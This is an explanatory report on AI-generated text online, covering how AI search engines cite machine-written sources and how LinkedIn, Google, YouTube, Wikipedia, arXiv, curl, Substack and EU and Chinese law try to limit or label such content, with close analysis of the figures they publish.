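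AI search engines, which write an answer and cite web pages, also use machine-written sources. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four of these engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of the cited sources, and Pangram classified about 16% of those as machine-written.

| AI search engine | Machine-written sources |
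|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The rates for individual engines are probably too low, because they appear to count a source as human-written when the researchers couldn't extract its text. Pangram may also have missed some machine-written text. Of 105 articles from sites known for publishing AI content, it classified about 31% as human, although people may have written some of those.

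Graphite found a higher rate for ChatGPT, 18%. It counted only articles and listicles, and its questions were based on search terms from ten categories, including technology and finance. Allaham and Diakopoulos included every kind of page with readable text, and their questions often led to government sites and scientific papers. The two studies also used different detectors, so the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT's sources changed.

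Most of the machine-written sources came from sites that the engines rarely cited. The 25 most cited sites supplied only 2.9% of them. A page that hardly anyone visits can therefore influence an answer that people read. Factually, one of the most frequent suppliers, calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and warns on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard." But other machine-written sources came from a US government archive of medical papers, and the researchers didn't check whether any of the sources were accurate.

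## What platforms and communities have done about it

Publishing AI-generated text in volume is profitable because each piece costs almost nothing to produce and a few attract readers. Platforms and communities can show a piece to fewer people, stop paying for it, reject it, or tell readers how it was written.

| What the measure changes | Example | Who may suffer by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | LinkedIn stops recommending generic posts to strangers | People whose plain writing looks generic |
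| Pay | YouTube refuses to pay for mass-produced videos | People who make videos without appearing in them |
| Admission | Wikipedia bans articles that a language model generated | Editors who write well with a model |
| Labelling | Substack lets readers scan a post for AI text | Writers whom the detector misjudges |

Some of these measures depend on knowing who or what wrote a text. Others are based on the text's quality, its purpose or how much the same account publishes. These don't require detecting authorship, but they have other problems.

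### LinkedIn's limits on reach

In May 2026, the LinkedIn executive Laura Lorenzetti announced that the site would stop recommending generic posts to people outside the author's network. According to Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*, the author's connections and followers can still see a post flagged as generic. LinkedIn said it was targeting engagement bait, recycled "thought leadership" and obvious AI phrasing such as "it's not X, it's Y". It still welcomes posts written with AI help if they contain original ideas.

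An ordinary AI detector can't enforce this rule, because the rule is about quality. Entrepreneur reports that LinkedIn had editors and content managers label thousands of posts as generic or original, usually with several people reading each one, and trained its software on the labels. The software also checks how quickly and how often an account comments, since a person can't read and answer fifty posts in ten minutes.

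LinkedIn said that its system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time in early tests, but The Next Web points out that the company gave no data on false positives, or worthwhile posts flagged as generic. If the 94% is the share of generic posts the system catches, the figure doesn't measure how often it flags worthwhile ones.

| False positive rate | Generic posts flagged | Worthwhile posts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
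|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,880 | 80 | 4% |
| 5% | 1,880 | 400 | 18% |
| 10% | 1,880 | 800 | 30% |

"Correctly" presumably means the system agreed with LinkedIn's own reviewers. The copy-editors in the study by Shaib and colleagues hardly agreed on which texts were slop. LinkedIn's reviewers worked from detailed definitions, so they may have agreed more often, but other careful readers might still disagree with them.

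On 30 July, LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post and withdrew its own "enhance your post" tool. LinkedIn's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, said that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes", and that members' reports would help LinkedIn tune its models, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Those reports are only one of several signals the software uses, according to SiliconANGLE. LinkedIn also began telling authors privately when their posts seemed inauthentic or other members had flagged them.

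Most people can't reliably recognize machine-written posts, so a click on this button is better evidence that a post annoyed someone than that a machine wrote it. Annoyance may be more useful for ranking a feed, but people can also click because they dislike the author or disagree with the post.

In August, LinkedIn reported that the button had passed a million clicks within two weeks. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports a million people, while TechSpot reports a million uses. Even a million people would be less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users, although many of them rarely visit the site.

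LinkedIn also has staff who advise executives and other prominent members on their posts. In Egypt Independent's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026), a reprint of a CNN article, LinkedIn's editor-in-chief Dan Roth says that people often publish something from Claude or Gemini and then ask the team why it did badly. He says the team responds by asking whether they enjoyed reading it themselves.

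### What the 40% figure cannot show

LinkedIn's main evidence of success is another figure from August. According to Stuff, Srinivasan said that posts the company classes as slop were getting 40% fewer views than a few weeks earlier. This is a fall in total views across all such posts, not necessarily in the views of each one.

Suppose 1,000 posts classed as slop used to get 1,000 views each, or a million in total. The total would fall to 600,000 if every post lost 40% of its views, if half the posts lost 80% and the rest lost nothing, or if authors published 400 fewer posts and LinkedIn did nothing. As TechSpot notes, we can't tell from the figure whether people are publishing less AI-generated text.

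LinkedIn also updated its software during this period. If the new version classed fewer posts as slop, measured views of slop would fall even if members saw the same feed. They would also fall if authors who still have nothing to say stopped writing "it's not X, it's Y", because their posts might no longer be classed as slop. When the system wrongly flags a good post, the views that post loses count towards the 40% drop.

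A randomised test would be much more informative. LinkedIn could switch the system off for a small random group of members, then ask readers to rate posts from feeds with and without it, without telling them which is which. Comparing the ratings would show whether the system improves the feed, and the posts that appear only when it is off would include any it suppresses by mistake.

### Whether the feed has changed

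Outside counts suggest that machine-written posts are still common on LinkedIn. A browser extension from the detector company GPTZero checks posts as its users scroll. It flagged about 30% of LinkedIn posts in March 2026 and 42% in July, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026). GPTZero's own report, *Scrolling through ghosts* (Mangla and Cui, 2026), gives 42% for the whole period from July to October, so the share can't have fallen much after July.

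| Platform | Posts flagged as AI, July to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% |
| Facebook | 25% |
| X | 13% |
| Reddit and YouTube | About 5% each |

LinkedIn's 40% fall in views of posts it considers generic and GPTZero's steady 42% share of posts it considers machine-written can both be right. Suppose a feed shows 100 posts, of which 42 are machine-written, and LinkedIn considers ten of those generic. If LinkedIn removes four of the ten, 38 of the remaining 96 posts, or about 40%, are still machine-written.

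The rise since March is less certain, because the people who had installed the extension by July may follow different accounts from the earlier users. The trend across all platforms is even harder to interpret. Social Media Today's *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* (2026) reports a rise from 10% early in the year to 19% in July, but the first figure covers three platforms and the second covers five. The overall share has since stayed at 18–19%. The platforms' measures might explain this, but the share might have levelled off without them. Shibu's *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (2026) reports that LinkedIn disputes the detection companies' estimates.

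Whether limits on reach discourage authors depends on whom they want to reach. The consultant in an earlier example spends $1 worth of her time on a generated post that brings in $2 of business on average. If LinkedIn shows the post only to her own network, it is still worth writing unless more than half of that business came from people outside it.

In November, LinkedIn extended its limits to comments. It now ranks suspected AI comments lower in the default order and tries to notify authors only of comments they are likely to care about. Social Media Today's *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (2026) reports that views of slop comments fell by more than 20% in tests. For someone who pays $30 a month for a commenting tool, losing a fifth of their views raises the price per view as much as an increase to $37.50 a month would, which probably wouldn't make many people cancel. The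 change to notifications may matter more, because many of these commenters want the author to notice them.

### Google's rule on pages made in bulk

In March 2024, Google banned "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The rule applies whether a language model or a freelancer wrote the pages. It would therefore cover a content farm like those that existed before AI, but not a plumber who has a model write one clear page about prices and opening hours.

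Google can rank an offending site lower or remove it from its results. It also banned buying expired web addresses mainly to help poor material rank well, a common practice among the content farms described earlier. In April 2024, it said its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. Like LinkedIn's 40%, this figure is based on the company's own definition of the problem, and outsiders can't check it.

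Google has to infer a site's purpose from its pages, so a small publisher who covers hundreds of products honestly may look much like one who has never touched any of them. Google notifies owners when its staff penalise a site, but not when its software lowers a site's ranking, so an owner may never learn what went wrong.

### Stopping the payments

Medium has barred machine-written stories from its payment scheme since May 2024, but they still appear on the site. Pangram's extension classified about 30% of the Medium posts its users saw in 2026 as fully AI-generated. The people who posted them may have broken the rule, or they may want something other than payment, such as clients or links to their own sites.

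YouTube clarified in July 2025 that it doesn't pay for mass-produced or repetitive videos. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the platform went further in January 2026 and removed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Removing so few channels can make a difference when their audiences are this large.

Constantin reports that some people who make videos without appearing in them say YouTube's measures have hurt them too, because its algorithm now favours hosts who appear on camera. It is unclear from these complaints how many people lost views or whether the measures were the cause. YouTube has also begun asking viewers to rate videos for AI slop on a five-point scale, which raises the same problem as LinkedIn's button. Writers would be even more exposed to such mistakes, because showing their faces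 wouldn't prove that they wrote a text.

Advertising networks could apply the same approach to websites. He and Govindan traced one advertising account to 18 sites, and closing it would cut off the advertising income of all of them without anyone having to judge individual posts. A mistaken closure would do just as much damage to an honest owner, so the owner would need a quick way to appeal.

### Limits on new books and accounts

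In September 2023, Amazon limited self-publishers to three new titles a day. That still allowed more than 1,000 books a year, over five times the output of the novelist who released about 200 romances under 21 pen names. The limit could stop someone from uploading a hundred books in an afternoon, but hardly anyone who writes or edits their own books would notice it. A limit of one book a month would reduce the advantage of publishing in volume far more, but would also block small publishers and authors reissuing their older books.

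Amazon also requires self-publishers to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text. They don't have to disclose text they wrote themselves and used a model to correct. Amazon doesn't show these disclosures to shoppers.

Automated accounts can overwhelm a platform that lets anyone join. Digg, a link-sharing site, shut down its app and laid off staff in March 2026 because it couldn't control such accounts. Rogelberg quotes the company as saying that spammers arrived within hours of its trial launch, after noticing that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. They had a reason to post even if nobody read their posts, so ranking the posts lower in the feed would have done little to discourage them.

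### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia relies on volunteers to check what others add. In 2023, its editors thought a ban on AI was too harsh, partly because some found AI useful for drafting. Researchers at Princeton later found that about 5% of roughly 3,000 new English articles from August 2024 were AI-generated. By the summer of 2025, one editor who reviews new articles described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

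In August 2025, the English Wikipedia began letting administrators immediately delete machine-written pages that nobody seems to have checked. Deleting a poor article normally takes a week of discussion. Evidence that a page went unchecked includes phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and references to works that don't exist, but em dashes and words that chatbots favour aren't enough.

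The exception should lead to few wrongful deletions, because people almost never produce such evidence without a chatbot. But careful users can avoid it by removing the leftover phrase and checking the references. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, called speedy deletion a "band-aid".

In March 2026, the English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles. Editors may still use a model to copy-edit their own writing or to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. The ban applies even when the text is accurate and well written. Its supporters argued that model-generated text often breaks Wikipedia's basic rules, such as those on sourcing. The ban also saves editors work, because they can object to machine-written text without first finding the errors in it.

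Software helps enforce these rules. Since December 2025, a filter has logged edits that may contain AI-generated text, and since September 2026 another has logged possible AI-sourced citations. That month Wikipedia also began warning people when they paste text that contains hidden data from a chatbot. A mistaken warning does little harm because an honest writer can ignore it.

None of this shows how much machine-written text remains on Wikipedia. Researchers could repeat the Princeton count using the same detectors on articles from before and after the ban, though the detectors would still miss text from editors who disguise their use of AI.

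### When checking costs more than sending

Places that promise to read everything they receive can be overwhelmed even if they accept none of it. A sender gains from one more submission whenever

> chance of acceptance × reward > cost of sending

but the cost to the people who check submissions is

> number of submissions × time to check each one

The sender doesn't have to review the submissions. Suppose a magazine pays $500 for a story, and a generated story costs five cents to produce and has a one in 5,000 chance of acceptance. Each submission earns the sender ten cents on average, so it makes sense to send as many as possible. If an editor needs five minutes to reject each one, the magazine spends more than 400 hours on rejections for every generated story it accepts.

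The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* faced this problem within three months of ChatGPT's release. Its editor, Neil Clarke, banned about 100 people for machine-written or plagiarised stories in January 2023 and more than 500 in the first 20 days of February. He then closed submissions for several weeks, which also shut out honest writers. He said that most of the stories were easy to recognise and that many seemed to come from people following advice on making money quickly. A fee of a dollar per story could deter those people, but it would also deter new writers and those in poorer countries.

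Checking a report of a software fault takes even longer. The volunteers behind curl, a program that transfers data for billions of devices, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. In July 2025, the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports described real flaws, and that about 20% were AI slop. Three or four people spent half an hour or more on each report, so the team spent at least 30 person-hours for each real flaw.

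Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. This removed the incentive to send worthless reports, but it also ended payments to people who found real flaws. Stenberg did not object to AI itself. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers had used AI tools to find faults in curl and sent the project a list, which led to dozens of fixes. In spring 2026, Stenberg said the slop had largely been replaced by a large volume of reports, many of them good, which still took him hours a day. Better models can therefore improve the quality of reports without reducing the work of checking them.

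Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, now accept fewer kinds of paper. In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. It had been receiving hundreds of reviews a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references. The rule leaves most of the checking to journals and conferences. It also delays researchers whose useful review or position paper hasn't been accepted yet, whether or not they used AI.

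In 2026, arXiv also announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear proof that nobody checked a model's output, such as invented references. The ban makes careless submissions riskier without adding work for careful authors. Such bans work best where people submit under their real names, because a banned spammer on an anonymous platform can open another account.

### Labels, and the laws that require them

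Substack leaves the decision to readers. In July 2026, it added a Pangram tool that lets them scan a post or comment and see an estimate of how much of it involved AI. PYMNTS's *LinkedIn’s Feed Is 41% Fake and the Cleanup Starts Now* suggests that Substack and LinkedIn chose different measures because LinkedIn sells attention, while a newsletter platform depends on subscribers' trust in particular writers. A wrong label could especially hurt a writer who relies on subscriptions for income.

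The European Union and China both require labels for some machine-written text. Two such duties under the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. One requires companies that provide text generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it, unless the tool only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user wrote. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market a few extra months to comply.

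Under the Act's other duty, organisations and professionals who publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

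This leaves out most of the text that people complain about. An empty post about leadership probably isn't about a matter of public interest. A newspaper that has an editor check its machine-written weather reports doesn't have to label them. A content farm would have to label its news articles if nobody reviewed them, but its owner could claim that somebody had, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove.

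China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to more text and require more of platforms. Text generators must add a visible notice where their output could mislead the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. People who post AI-generated text must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden label and the declaration, and add a notice of their own.

| What the platform finds | Notice it must show |
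|---|---|
| A hidden label in the file | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

The hidden label works badly for writing because it is stored in the file's data, which is lost when someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a post. The platform then has to rely on the user's honesty or on a detector, which can wrongly flag human writing. Users can also ask for text without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it themselves.

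Neither law deals with quality. A company can publish a thousand empty pages a day in either place if it labels them as required.

### People who write with help, and platforms that sell it

Measures against machine-written text can harm people who use a model to express something worth reading. A detector may give the same label to a post that a model wrote from someone's detailed notes and one generated from a single sentence, and some readers skip flagged posts. James Noll, a software engineer in Manchester who uses an AI-detection tool on LinkedIn, told Bloomberg that he doesn't open posts it flags, according to Deccan Chronicle.

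This matters most for people who find writing hard, including those who work in a second language. Roth acknowledges that "not everyone is a born communicator", and LinkedIn's rule protects such people in principle because it allows AI help with original ideas. Wikipedia's rule protects fewer of them, because it lets people use a model to correct a rough paragraph they wrote but not to write one from their sources and notes.

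Rules about quality are therefore fairer to these writers than rules about authorship, but quality is harder to judge consistently. Wikipedia can accept a stricter rule because its volunteers have little time and a false sentence can mislead readers for years. A social network has less reason to exclude everyone who uses a model, since a dull post disappears from view within days.

Critics also object that platforms sell the tools whose output they now suppress. LinkedIn began offering AI features to paying members in 2023. When it announced its limits in May 2026, it still had a "rewrite with AI" button, according to Engadget, and offered to draft posts and suggest comments, according to The Next Web. LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, is one of OpenAI's largest investors.

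Selling a writing tool is consistent with refusing to promote the worst writing people produce with it. A tool that suggests comments is harder to defend, since it lets people reply to posts they haven't read. Withdrawing "enhance your post" removed part of the conflict but probably not much of the slop, because members can paste text from other chatbots. Hutchinson (2026) concludes in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* that social platforms overestimated how much their audiences wanted AI.

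LinkedIn defines slop, decides which posts to suppress and publishes the only figures on how well this works, which is a greater problem than the sale of writing tools. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from very large platforms, including LinkedIn, to study serious risks to the public. If regulators accept that suppressing legitimate speech is such a risk, researchers could check LinkedIn's figures by requesting a random sample of flagged posts and counting how many were worth reading.
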